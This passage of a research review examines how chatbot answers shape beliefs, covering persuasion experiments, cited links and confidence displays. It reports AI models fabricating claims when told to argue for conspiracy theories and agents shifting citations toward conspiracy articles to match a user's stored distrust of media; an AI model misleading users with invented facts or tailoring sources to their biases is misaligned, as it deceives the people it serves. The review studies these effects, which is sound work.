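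The number of claims a chatbot makes is a better-supported explanation for its persuasiveness. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between all the conditions. But Hackenburg and colleagues did not vary the number of claims on its own. A model told to supply evidence also changes its tone and its choice of arguments, so the 0.3 figure may overstate the effect of one more claim. The number of claims also cannot explain the whole advantage of conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, GPT-4o's 3-point advantage over its static message would require about ten extra claims, but the average conversation contained fewer than six in total.

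A large number of claims can also be good evidence, so someone who hears ten independent, accurate reasons should change their belief more than someone who hears two. But it is a mistake to give inaccurate claims the same weight as accurate ones, and people seem to have done roughly that in the second conspiracy study. Claims supporting the conspiracy theories averaged 77 for accuracy and claims against them averaged 89, yet both moved belief by about 12 points.

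Forbidding a chatbot to make false claims weakened its case for conspiracy theories, but encouraging false claims did not strengthen its case on policy issues. The number of true facts available to each side may explain the difference. Anyone arguing about a tax or a railway can find accurate points for either side, so fabrication adds little. Few accurate points support the idea that the government sprays its citizens with chemicals from aircraft, so a chatbot forbidden to invent facts is left with hints and analogies.

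If that is right, the true position has an advantage in conversation when the chatbot makes only accurate claims and few true facts support the false position. Listeners' judgment contributes less to this advantage, because they are less persuaded by a case with fewer facts but rarely notice when some of the facts in a fuller case are invented. On many contested political questions, more than a few true facts support the false position. For example, a chatbot arguing that immigration takes jobs from citizens could accurately cite the hours that native-born teenagers lose and the studies that find negative effects on wages, without mentioning that total employment among citizens hardly changes.

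None of these experiments varied how many claims were true while keeping the number and style of claims the same, so none measured how well participants detect made-up claims. The studies by Hackenburg and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues also focused on opinions and votes, so their main results do not show how many people ended up believing the inaccurate claims they had heard.

### From assigned persuasion to ordinary use

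The persuasion experiments are good evidence of what a chatbot can do when someone instructs it to favour a position, whether that is a campaign or a company doing so quietly. They reveal little about how often ordinary answers mislead, because that depends on how often the model is wrong or one-sided without such instructions. The British research trials are more relevant to that question, and people in those trials ended up better informed.

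Several features of the persuasion experiments probably make their effects larger than those in daily life. Participants were paid to discuss a subject they might never have raised, heard nobody argue against the chatbot, and reported their opinions minutes after the conversation. In the conspiracy studies, they had also chosen theories they were undecided about. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would voluntarily sit through long, fact-heavy political conversations, and the voters who barely replied to the election chatbot suggest they are right.

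Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), but their views still shifted. Users who believe a chatbot is just answering a question have less reason to be on guard. Knowing that a chatbot is trying to persuade them may also matter less to people than thinking it favors the other party, since a warning of partisan bias did weaken the effect of a chatbot's corrections in an experiment on economic misconceptions.

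The two situations are also less distinct in practice than in the experiments, because users can tell a chatbot which side to argue. A leading question is usually not enough to make it take that side, since the models audited before the 2026 midterms refuted most false premises. But someone who asks for the strongest case that an election was stolen gives the chatbot nearly the same instruction that Costello and colleagues gave GPT-4o, which almost always complied. Newer models may refuse more often, or they may comply and argue better. Users who make such a request know the answer will be one-sided, but the conspiracy studies give little reason to think they could tell which parts of it were true.

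## Experiments that add citations and sources to AI answers

Links might help users judge which of a chatbot's claims are true, and most AI answers now include them. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran thousands of queries through Google and found that its AI answers showed references 92% of the time, but only 50% of the time for queries about Covid. In experiments, links make people trust an answer more, whether or not that trust is warranted. Links can also help people reject wrong answers, but mainly when they open the link and the page contradicts the answer, and most people don't open links.

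### A cue and a check

Readers can take the presence of a link as a sign that an answer was researched, or they can open the link and compare the answer with the page.

Readers have some reason to trust answers with links more, since the voting audits before the 2026 midterms suggest that chatbots do better when they look things up. But the presence of a link doesn't help readers tell right linked answers from wrong ones. If 92% of right answers and 92% of wrong answers have links, then by Bayes' rule a link should not change a reader's confidence. A reader who trusts linked answers more will accept more right answers and more wrong ones.

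Checking sources can help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, but only for the answers they check. Suppose a reader accepts 60% of wrong answers when there are no links. With links, the reader checks one answer in ten and catches every error, so acceptance of wrong answers falls to 54%. If seeing links also makes the reader 5 percentage points more likely to accept unchecked answers, acceptance rises to 58.5%, and the benefit of adding links shrinks from 6 percentage points to 1.5.

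### References on nine public questions

In the largest experiment on links, run in March and April 2024, Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 American adults the answers that Google's AI search had given to nine queries. Five were political questions adapted from topics that earlier research had found polarising: whether gun control increases or reduces crime, whether universal healthcare is good for citizens' health, whether immigration takes jobs from US citizens or creates them, whether civilian oversight of the police affects crime, and whether taxing the wealthy raises more revenue. The other four concerned inflation, jobs replaced by AI, adult vaccines and the harms of climate change.

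Li and Aral randomly assigned people to six groups of about 800 each. Everyone read the same text, which one group saw as a plain AI answer and another as an ordinary search result. The other four groups saw the AI answer with one addition: reference links, coloured highlighting of uncertain passages, a line giving the share of users who had found such answers helpful, or an introductory explanation of how AI search works. The highlighting lowered trust. After each answer, people rated how accurate, believable, complete, trustworthy and unbiased it was on seven-point scales, and the trust score was the average of the five ratings.

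| Comparison | Difference in trust | Difference in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| references, against a plain AI answer | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| one invalid reference, against all valid | −0.02 (could be chance) | −0.01 (could be chance) |
| explanation of AI search, against a plain AI answer | −0.01 (could be chance) | +0.01 (could be chance) |
| negative user feedback, against positive | −0.21 | −0.29 |
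| same text as ordinary search, against a plain AI answer | +0.04 | +0.14 |

The effect of references is real but very small. The main analysis treated each person's nine ratings as independent, which overstates the certainty of every result. Li and Aral also ran a stricter test in which they repeatedly reshuffled the group assignments and counted how often chance alone produced a difference as large. This happened 3% of the time for references, so that finding holds up. It happened 27% of the time for the finding that people trust text less when they think an AI wrote it, so only the difference in willingness to share holds up for that comparison.

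The most quoted result is that invalid references raised trust as much as valid ones. To make an answer's references invalid, Li and Aral replaced one link and left any others unchanged. In five of the seven answers they altered, the replacement was a broken link, which nobody could detect without clicking. In the other two, it led to a working but irrelevant page, and the estimate for those is too imprecise to rule out a noticeable loss of trust. Overall, a bad link could have cancelled up to about half of the small gain in trust from references. People spent about six seconds longer on answers with references, but the extra time didn't seem to help them spot bad links. They paid most attention to the first answer they saw, yet those who got a bad link in that answer trusted it no less than others did.

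The study measured trust, willingness to share, clicks and time spent, but not whether people ended up right about the facts. Higher trust is an improvement when the answer is right, and the study had no answer key to check that. The inflation question comes closest to testing overreliance, because Google's answer was partly wrong. It recommended increasing government spending and cutting taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article on "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Adding the references significantly raised trust in that answer.

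### Do references work on polarised topics?

When each topic was analyzed separately, references significantly raised trust in answers about police oversight, inflation and jobs replaced by AI. They had no significant effect for gun control, immigration, taxes, healthcare, vaccines or climate change. Links may not influence people on subjects where they have already taken sides. Someone with firm views on gun control, for example, may judge an answer by whether it agrees with them and ignore the links, and the gun control answer was the least trusted of the nine.

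The numbers don't support that conclusion, though. Each topic's result compares roughly 800 people who saw references with 800 who didn't. Given how much the ratings varied, an effect had to reach about 0.1 points to be statistically significant, and the average effect was 0.09. If references had raised trust by exactly 0.09 points on every topic, about three or four of the nine would have reached significance by chance, and three did. A separate test did find that the effect on trust differed between topics by more than chance would explain, but it can't identify which topics differed, and there was no sign of such differences for willingness to share. The results also don't divide neatly by how political the question was, since police oversight came from the polarising set and vaccines did not.

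References raised trust more among Democrats than among Republicans, who trusted AI search more to begin with. This difference calls for the same caution, because only 24% of the sample leaned Republican, compared with 58% Democratic. The Republican result comes from about 200 people who saw references and slightly fewer who didn't. Li and Aral also found larger effects among people without a college degree and people who had never worked in technology.

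### Invented approval and an explanation of the system

The feedback line affected trust more than twice as much as the references did. It showed the percentage of users who had found AI information on the topic helpful, but Li and Aral drew that number at random, between 65 and 95 for some answers and between 5 and 35 for others. People trusted the same text 0.21 points more when the number was high, even though it was unrelated to whether the answer was right. A low number significantly reduced trust on every topic except immigration and healthcare, and those exceptions may be chance, for the reasons just given. A real approval score on a political answer would be hardly more informative than a random one if users voted for answers that favoured their side.

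The explanation stated that Google's AI search reduces errors by drawing on high-quality web pages but can still misread sources and show bias, among other problems. The explanation had no significant effect on trust for any topic, but people who had never used generative AI trusted the answers more after reading it. They seem to have taken a balanced description as a recommendation.

### Citations chosen at random

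In the experiment by Li and Aral, at most one link per answer was bad. Ding, Facciani and colleagues, in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, tested answers in which every citation was irrelevant. Each of their 303 participants asked GPT-4 ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some got answers with no citations, some with one and some with five. About half of those given citations got the top Google results for the text of the answer, and the rest got links from answers to earlier participants' questions. The citations appeared as numbers in brackets, and hovering over a number showed the web address.

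People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and five citations raised trust no more than one. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, which seems to contradict Li and Aral. But people hovered over a citation on only 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.8%, and until they hovered, a random citation looked the same as a relevant one. Even if those who checked had lowered their rating by a full point, the average across all answers would have dropped by only 0.1.

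Of the people shown citations, 42% checked at least one, so some may have found an absurd link and distrusted later answers without checking again. The difference between the groups may also be due to chance. The random group had 87 people and the relevant group 110, and the analysis appears to count each person's ten ratings separately, which overstates the certainty that the groups differed.

People gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they checked. Ding and colleagues read this as support for a theory in which trust means not monitoring someone, so people check when they are already suspicious. Alternatively, checking may have made people suspicious, because some of the links were irrelevant. When people checked a random citation, their average trust was 7.55, statistically no different from the 7.73 for answers with no citations. Looking at the address therefore removed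 the advantage of a bad citation without lowering trust below the level for uncited answers, which is reasonable because an irrelevant link is no evidence that the answer is false.

This is also one of the few experiments in which people worded their own political questions. They trusted the answers to those questions more than answers to other questions. Ding and colleagues suspect that people phrase political questions to suit what they already believe and so get answers they like. But nobody graded the answers, so the extra trust may have been deserved. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to check a citation.

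### Sources that exposed wrong answers

The best evidence that links can improve discernment comes from a study of trivia questions. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight yes-or-no or two-choice questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI called Theta answered every question and was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The explanations were the supporting details that a chatbot normally gives for its answer, unlike the one Li and Aral used, which described how the system works.

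The first three columns of figures below come from the experiment. The last two estimate how often people would end up with the right answer if the AI were right 50% or 90% of the time and people responded to it as they did in the experiment.

| Added to the bare answer | Agreed with AI when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Gap, in points | People right, AI 50% accurate | People right, AI 90% accurate |
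|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 | 51.5% | 74.2% |

The gaps are negative because of how Kim and colleagues chose the questions. They kept only those that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answer usually sounded more plausible. The important comparison is between rows. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources alone increased agreement with right answers by 6 points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10, which is what a display that improves discernment should do.

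Chatbots nearly always explain their answers, so the practical comparison is between the second row and the fourth. Adding sources to an explained answer barely changed acceptance of right answers and cut acceptance of wrong ones by about 6 points. Dropping the explanation would lead people to reject more wrong answers, but also more right ones. On these figures, the lost right answers outweigh the caught errors once the AI is right more than about 57% of the time. This calculation holds reliance fixed, though people who used an AI that was right nine times in ten would probably come to rely on it more.

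Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers exposed the error by contradicting themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. People still agreed with the self-contradictory answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The contradictions were not randomly assigned to questions, so some of the difference may be due to the questions themselves.

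Sources made people more accurate in this experiment, but they also acted as a cue that made people who were still wrong more confident. When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources raised people's confidence in their final answers from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale, though only 32% of those answers were right. The share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65% to 47%.

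The links Kim and colleagues used were better than many that users will see. They were real and relevant, and the pages were mostly accurate, so people who opened one often found the AI's error. The participants also had no political stake in the questions, which covered topics such as the water content of lungs. A partisan has more reason to doubt a page that contradicts a welcome answer.

### Whether people open the links

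People opened at least one source 26% of the times Kim and colleagues offered them, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source finished with the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% when they were offered sources but didn't open one and about 20% when the answer came without sources. People chose whether to click, so these gaps may partly reflect differences between those who clicked and those who didn't. Even among people who opened a source, 63% of final answers matched the AI's mistake. Some may have opened a page that did not address the question, since each person saw three links drawn at random from a longer list.

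People clicked more often when someone was watching. In a preliminary study by the same team, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, and they clicked on sources 64% of the time. Figures from unobserved use are closer to the lower rate. *The Rise of AI Search* cites a Pew Research Center analysis in which people who saw an AI summary clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, versus 15% without a summary. In the user study reported in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), people hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every system tested. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was high even for systems whose references were less accurate.

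Hovering is more common than clicking, probably because it takes less time. In the trivia experiment, people who opened a source spent about twice as long on the question (2.1 minutes versus 1.1). A box that showed the relevant passage when the user hovered would therefore reach more people than a link to a long page. Aral and colleagues similarly propose linking every significant claim to the exact passage that supports it. Ding and colleagues' experiment didn't test showing the passage, since hovering revealed only an address. Readers can sometimes tell from an address that a source is irrelevant, but they need the text to find out that a relevant source contradicts the answer.

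Developers have little commercial reason to make citations easier to check. *Search Arena* (2025), which collected users' choices between pairs of answers from AI search systems, found that people preferred answers with more citations. A company that tuned its model to these preferences could satisfy users just by adding links.

### What a reader who clicks would find

A careful reader who opens a cited link will see the error if the model misread a good page or answered without reading it. If the page itself is wrong or slanted, it will support the answer, so opening it won't expose the error. A user who followed ChatGPT's link to the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, the site that wrote only about one Democratic candidate, would have found just what ChatGPT reported.

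Checking citations can be very effective against the first kind of error. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested seven configurations of models with web search and checked whether the pages they cited supported their claims. The citations failed to support the answer in 27 of 33 cases when the answer was outdated, and in 6 of 694 when it was current. A reader who opened every link and rejected any answer the page didn't support would have caught about four-fifths of the outdated answers and lost fewer than one in a hundred of the current ones. However, the sample included only 33 citations for outdated answers, and an outdated answer is a different problem from one that partisans dispute. The models often wrote from the short previews in search results without opening the page, which may explain why outdated claims appeared beside links that contradicted them.

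A link that doesn't support its claim is a useful warning of error only if correct answers seldom have such links. Earlier systems did not meet this condition. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) cites an audit in which sources fully supported only 51.5% of cited statements, and other work showing that correct answers can also misrepresent their sources. A reader who rejected every unsupported claim from such a system would reject many true ones. The later figures are much better, though the two audits used different questions and standards. If they hold for political questions, checking a link is more useful now than when Li and Aral or Ding and colleagues ran their experiments, and the main obstacle is that few people do it.

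### When the outlet has a political reputation

On contested facts, a link also shows readers whose reporting the answer relies on, and some trust the outlet's name instead of checking the source. In a study described in the Columbia Journalism Review, participants reported scanning citations for names such as CNN or the *New York Times* and often not clicking. Nick Hagar, one of the researchers, said some called this "a transitive property", meaning that because they trusted CNN, they could trust the AI that cited it. AOP's *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (2026) describes the same pattern as a paradox, since users are less likely to click through to sources they trust more. The pattern remains plausible even though AOP has an interest in it, as it represents online publishers, who lose visitors when people don't click.

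Judging an answer by the outlet it cites fails when the AI has misreported what the outlet published. Its effect also depends on partisanship, since a conservative who distrusts CNN could reject an accurate answer because it cites CNN. Links would then not reduce anyone's overreliance and would increase underreliance among people who dislike the outlet.

How often this happens is uncertain. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) examined citations in real conversations. According to a summary by Everything PR, neither the political leaning nor the quality of the cited sources significantly affected user satisfaction. This is weak evidence that the cited outlet makes no difference to whether users believe answers on contested facts, because only 9% of the citations were to news organisations, most of the questions were probably not political, and a user can be satisfied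 with an answer without believing it.

The experiment by He and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of the cited outlet, because its left-leaning and right-leaning bots cited different outlets. The bots' lean had only a limited effect on what people accepted. But the bots also differed in their instructions, answers and accuracy, so the experiment can't isolate the outlets' effect. That would require showing people the same answer and the same linked passage under different outlet names, such as Fox News, Reuters and MSNBC, for both right and wrong answers.

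If outlets do influence acceptance, citing sources that each user already trusts could make accurate answers more persuasive, but it could also make wrong answers more acceptable. An accurate report from Fox News that immigration hasn't lowered citizens' employment might persuade a Republican who would dismiss the same report from the *New York Times*. Some models already adjust their sources to the user, with poor results. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) gave AI agents a stored memory that the user distrusted mainstream media. The agents' first three citations shifted politically to the right, and Claude Opus 5.5 cited misinformation or conspiracy articles in 54% of its answers, up from 24% with no such memory. The three OpenAI models tested never cited any. An answer can cite a conspiracy article in order to rebut it, but a user who judges answers by their sources may not read far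 enough to notice.

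## Experiments that show how certain the AI is

Checking a link takes time, and most people skip it. A confidence figure, or a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", takes almost no time to read and could show users which answers to check. But in experiments, most uncertainty displays have raised or lowered trust in right and wrong answers alike. Often the displays could hardly have helped users tell them apart, because the confidence shown had little to do with whether the answer was right.

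### Where a confidence figure comes from

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes, as background to its experiment, three main ways developers can get a confidence figure from a language model. One uses token probabilities. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every candidate for the next token a probability. Developers can read the probability of the token it chose, or average the probabilities of several tokens to get a figure for a word or sentence.

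The probability a model gives each word measures how predictable the wording is. A model that could equally well write "fell", "dropped" or "declined" splits the probability among them, although all three state the same fact. Researchers can get a probability that better reflects whether the answer is true by limiting the possible responses. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared the probabilities of the letters A to D on multiple-choice questions. For short answers, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true".

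Developers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works with any chatbot, but the percentage is generated text, and earlier work cited by Steyvers and colleagues found it less accurate than reading the probabilities directly. They can instead ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. A model that gives a different voting deadline each time is guessing. But a model that has learned an outdated deadline may repeat it every time, so consistent answers can still be wrong.

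### "The model may be wrong" and "experts disagree"

All these figures concern the model's answer, and none of them measures whether the evidence on a question is divided. If a user asks whether immigration lowers the pay of the least educated citizens, a good model answers that economists disagree, and it should be very confident in that answer. The same model may be unsure about a county's new rule on mail ballots, even though the county clerk could quickly settle the question.

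Forcing the model to call the wage claim true or false doesn't help, because a confidence of 50% could mean either that the studies conflict or that the model has little information about them. Even 90% confidence could mean only that one side's view appears more often in its training text.

Users need to know whether an answer is uncertain because the model may be wrong or because experts disagree. They should look the answer up if the model may be wrong, but if experts disagree, they will find the same disagreement elsewhere and should stay unsure.

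People do mix the two up. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked people who had read hedged answers to medical questions why the AI was unsure. When the hedge was "It's not clear, but" or similar, 51.5% mentioned conflicting or unreliable information or a hard question, and 7.4% mentioned the AI's own limits. When it was "I'm not sure, but", the figures were 41.3% and 20.7%. So even a hedge in the first person, which is plainly about the speaker, led twice as many people to blame the evidence or the question as to blame the AI. (Both groups were wrong, because the researchers had added the hedges at random.)

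Percentages are no clearer. For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight young Americans who use chatbots. Some thought a confidence percentage meant the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it meant the share of the answer that was accurate or that matched its source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several changed their interpretation during the interview. The sample is too small to show how common each interpretation is, but the interpretations call for very different amounts of checking.

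### What the display has to get right

A confidence display informs users only if the stated confidence is higher, on average, for right answers than for wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot gets 80 of 100 answers right, and labels 90% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones "high confidence". The label then covers 72 right answers and 10 wrong ones, so 88% of the labeled answers are right. Of the 18 unlabeled answers, only 8 are right, or 44%. If the chatbot labels 90% of its wrong answers too, 80% of answers are right with or without the label, so the label doesn't help users judge which answers are right.

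Good calibration is not enough to help users pick out a model's errors. If a model labels every answer "80% sure" and is right 80% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its right and wrong answers carry the same label.

An uninformative display could still help people indirectly if it led them to check the AI's answers more often. The benefit would then depend on what they found.

### Coloured highlighting on political answers

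In the largest test with political material, Li and Aral gave one group of 817 people Google's answers to nine public questions with some passages highlighted. The researchers assigned the colours by hand, without using the model's probabilities. They marked statements with a valid reference in green and claims for which they had found conflicting evidence online in orange. They told participants that green meant Google Search had found similar content, and that orange meant it had found different content or nothing relevant. The colours were therefore at least as close to a disagreement signal as to a confidence score, though the paper describes them as showing the AI's confidence.

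People trusted the highlighted answers 0.16 points less on a seven-point scale than the same answers without highlighting, and were 0.18 points less willing to share them. Li and Aral report that this happened both when an answer had only orange passages and when it also had green ones. That would be discouraging, because it would mean that people trust an AI less for showing its uncertainty even when it also shows what it is sure of.

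Their own estimates cast doubt on the second half of that claim. Each participant saw some answers with both colours and some with orange alone, and trust was 0.34 points lower with orange alone. If each version made up half of the answers, orange alone lowered trust by about 0.33 points and the two colours together barely changed it. Even if only a third had orange alone, the two colours together lowered trust by just 0.04 points. The green passages seem to have roughly cancelled the effect of the orange ones.

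Highlighting significantly lowered trust in the answers about inflation, taxes, healthcare, vaccines and climate change, but not in those about gun control, police oversight, immigration or jobs replaced by AI. As with references, the split doesn't match how polarising the questions were, since taxes and healthcare are in the first group and guns and immigration in the second. A separate test found that the effect varied between topics more than chance would explain. But the topics themselves may not be the cause, because the colours marked different claims in each answer and presumably covered more of some answers than others.

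The experiment measured trust, so we don't know whether people got better at telling accurate answers from faulty ones. Like the faulty inflation answer, the vaccine answer contained a known error, giving a much narrower age range for a booster than its source did. Trust in both answers fell, as it should have. Trust also fell in the answer on the harms of climate change, where there was probably less reason for it to.

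The highlighting also did not make people read more carefully. People who saw highlighted answers spent about five seconds less on each one than people who saw plain answers, and even less when the only colour was orange. They seem to have treated orange as a reason to move on. Similarly, in one of the headline studies, "unverifiable" verdicts lowered trust in both true and false headlines.

### Hedges, plain statements and "undoubtedly"

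Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, changed the wording of answers instead of their colour. They had 304 Americans rate 12 factual claims and 12 opinions from 0 to 100, read an AI response to each, and rate them again. The opinions were controversial posts from Reddit. The factual claims were general knowledge, such as where the 2016 Olympics took place, so the study bears on political facts only indirectly.

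Low-confidence responses contained hedges such as "I'm not sure", and high-confidence ones contained phrases such as "undoubtedly". Medium-confidence responses had neither, which is how the model wrote by default. Each response was either short, with one fact and one source, or detailed, with at least two of each and some statistics.

Participants' ratings moved toward the AI's position by an average of 10.6 points after a hedged response, 15.6 after a plain one and 13.2 after an emphatic one. People were also more likely to change sides after a plain response than after a hedged one, but emphatic responses did not have this effect. Extra detail increased both the shift in ratings and the likelihood of changing sides, which is consistent with the persuasion experiments, where chatbots persuaded more when they made more claims.

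The AI was always right in the fact-checking task, so hedges could only do harm. The share of factual claims that people judged correctly rose from 63.3% to 80.0% after they read the responses. This result is slightly inflated because Wu and colleagues dropped ten people who got fewer than half of these claims right. The experiment shows that tone raises or lowers acceptance of the AI's answers, but it can't show whether a hedge would have protected anyone from a wrong answer, so it doesn't test discernment.

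People moved away from the AI's position in 23% of cases after reading a hedged response, and in about 18% after a plain or emphatic one. Much of this movement happened because people misread which side the AI was on. They did so in roughly one case in ten, and then moved away from its actual position 75% of the time, compared with 13% when they read it correctly. But hedged responses did not lead to more misreading, so the extra movement after them looks more like distrust. A reader may take "I'm not sure, but this is true" as a hint that it is false.

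Wording most affected people whose first rating was near the middle of the scale. If that holds in politics, a hedge will influence someone who has just come across a claim more than a partisan who has believed it for years.

### Ranges around public statistics

Before chatbots, researchers tested how people respond to official figures that come with a statement of uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four experiments with 4,249 people and a field test with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. Several of the figures were politically sensitive, including those on British unemployment, migration and the rise in global temperature.

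In the migration experiment, everyone read that 101,000 more people had come to Britain from the EU in 2017 than had left. Some also saw a range, from 68,000 to 132,000. Others read a sentence saying that the exact figure was uncertain and "could be higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, the sentence lowered trust in the number from 3.90 to 3.28, while the range caused no significant drop. Across the four experiments, ranges lowered trust in the numbers by 0.15 standard deviations and sentences lowered it by 0.55. Ranges had practically no effect on trust in the people who produced the numbers.

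The result was the same on the BBC site, where readers who saw that unemployment was 3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%", recognised that the figure was less certain but did not trust it less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same for Covid statistics in a survey experiment with 10,519 people. But in older studies, according to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a range made officials look honest and competent to many people but dishonest or incompetent to a sizeable minority.

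People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the migration figure less than people with positive attitudes, with or without a range, but both groups responded to the uncertainty in the same way. This suggests that a chatbot can give a range for a contested estimate without antagonising one side more than the other.

When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around an unemployment figure in an experiment, people saw the number as no more or less uncertain. They noticed the range but could not tell whether it was wide. If chatbot users treat "60% sure" and "90% sure" as the same admission of doubt, even a well-calibrated figure will not help them judge how much to trust an answer.

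These experiments used only real or realistic official statistics, so they did not test whether a range helps people reject a wrong number. A range also describes only the evidence, not the chance that the chatbot has misreported it. It still suits the wage question, where a chatbot can give the lowest and highest published estimates.

### Medical answers with hedges and highlighted words

Two experiments, both on nonpartisan medical topics, included wrong answers. In each, people answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from an AI that got four right, and they could also look things up.

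Kim and colleagues assigned 404 people to four groups. One group worked without AI, and one saw the AI's answers without hedges. In the other two, half of the answers began with a hedge, phrased in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but") and impersonally for the other ("It's not clear, but"). The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023, so the results are dated. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people answers with either no uncertainty display or one of three kinds: a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on individual words, darker where the token probability was lower.

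| Experiment and display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges: none | 88.5% | 67.0% | 21.5 |
| Hedges: "I'm not sure, but", on half the answers | 90.2% | 52.2% | 38.0 |
| Hedges: "It's not clear, but", on half the answers | 88.7% | 59.9% | 28.8 |
| Scores: none | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 |
| Scores: whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 |
| Scores: each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 |
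| Scores: individual words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 |

The first-person hedge helped participants tell right answers from wrong ones. It cut acceptance of wrong answers by 15 points without reducing acceptance of right ones, although this breakdown was exploratory. The impersonal hedge had a similar but weaker effect, and its overall effects on agreement and accuracy could be due to chance.

This improvement probably came from checking. It can't have come from information in the hedges, because the researchers placed them on right and wrong answers at random. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. The right answers were also available without the AI, since people who didn't have it correctly answered 65% of the questions it got wrong. But someone who searches for the truth about a contested political claim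 may land on a site that repeats the claim.

Random hedging would also have worse results with a more accurate AI. Within the impersonal group, a hedge reduced acceptance by 12 points when the answer was right and by 15 points when it was wrong. At those rates, for every 100 hedged answers from a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, users would accept about ten fewer right answers and one or two fewer wrong ones. The first-person hedge did less harm, but people who saw it were less willing to use the system again, which gives companies a reason to avoid it.

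None of the scores that Villavicencio and colleagues tested improved accuracy. Shading individual words raised acceptance of right and wrong answers by nearly the same amount, 5.9 and 5.6 points, so people trusted the AI more but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. One likely reason is that most words in a fluent answer are predictable, so only a few are shaded, and readers may conclude that the rest of the answer is sound.

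When the AI's reasoning steps had scores, people accepted its answers about as often, but the scores discouraged them from checking. They opened links for 32% of the answers, compared with 56% without scores, and searched the web less. Yet they were less confident in their own final answers. The display laid out claims for and against the answer, and some people seem to have treated it as a substitute for looking elsewhere. If a chatbot displayed its reasoning about a political claim this way, users could end up seeing only the chatbot's own view of the evidence.

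The score for the whole answer produced the smallest gap in the table, but the displays did not differ to a statistically significant degree in how people handled right and wrong answers. The shading came from token probabilities, while the other two displays used numbers the model stated itself, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the format from the quality of the figures. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately did not select answers with good uncertainty estimates, and note that models often remain overconfident when they are wrong.

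### Labels unrelated to the truth

Warren and colleagues, some of whom worked at Meta, ran the largest experiment on confidence labels, with 5,151 American chatbot users. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The answer was right or wrong, and most screenshots included a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence about whether sources agreed. The researchers varied confidence and correctness independently.

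On a five-point scale for accuracy, people rated answers labeled high confidence at 3.77 and those labeled low confidence at 3.62. They also rated right answers slightly higher than wrong ones, at 3.77 and 3.62, so the meaningless label affected ratings as much as whether the answer was right. The label's effect did not differ measurably between right and wrong answers, so it did not help people tell them apart.

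Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the differences between the kinds of display disappeared. This doesn't count heavily against the displays, because someone who has just learned the answer no longer needs a label about it. Trust rose by an average of 0.45 points when the chatbot was right and fell by 1.42 when it was wrong. Confident errors damaged trust the most. Warren and colleagues conclude that cautious labels may be preferable, but a chatbot that understated its confidence on every answer would protect its reputation while encouraging users to dismiss everything it said.

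Their separate survey of 1,000 Americans who use chatbots at least monthly found strong demand for such displays. 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident when asking for health or medical advice. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways they checked answers. They more often searched online or looked at the sources, which is sensible because a chatbot's own confidence rating may be unreliable.

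### Wording that matches the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues came closest to testing a display that meets the condition for being informative. They showed 301 people AI answers to exam and trivia questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The participants did not see the model's internal confidence. When the explanations were in the model's default style, people overestimated its accuracy, and their estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's own probabilities did.

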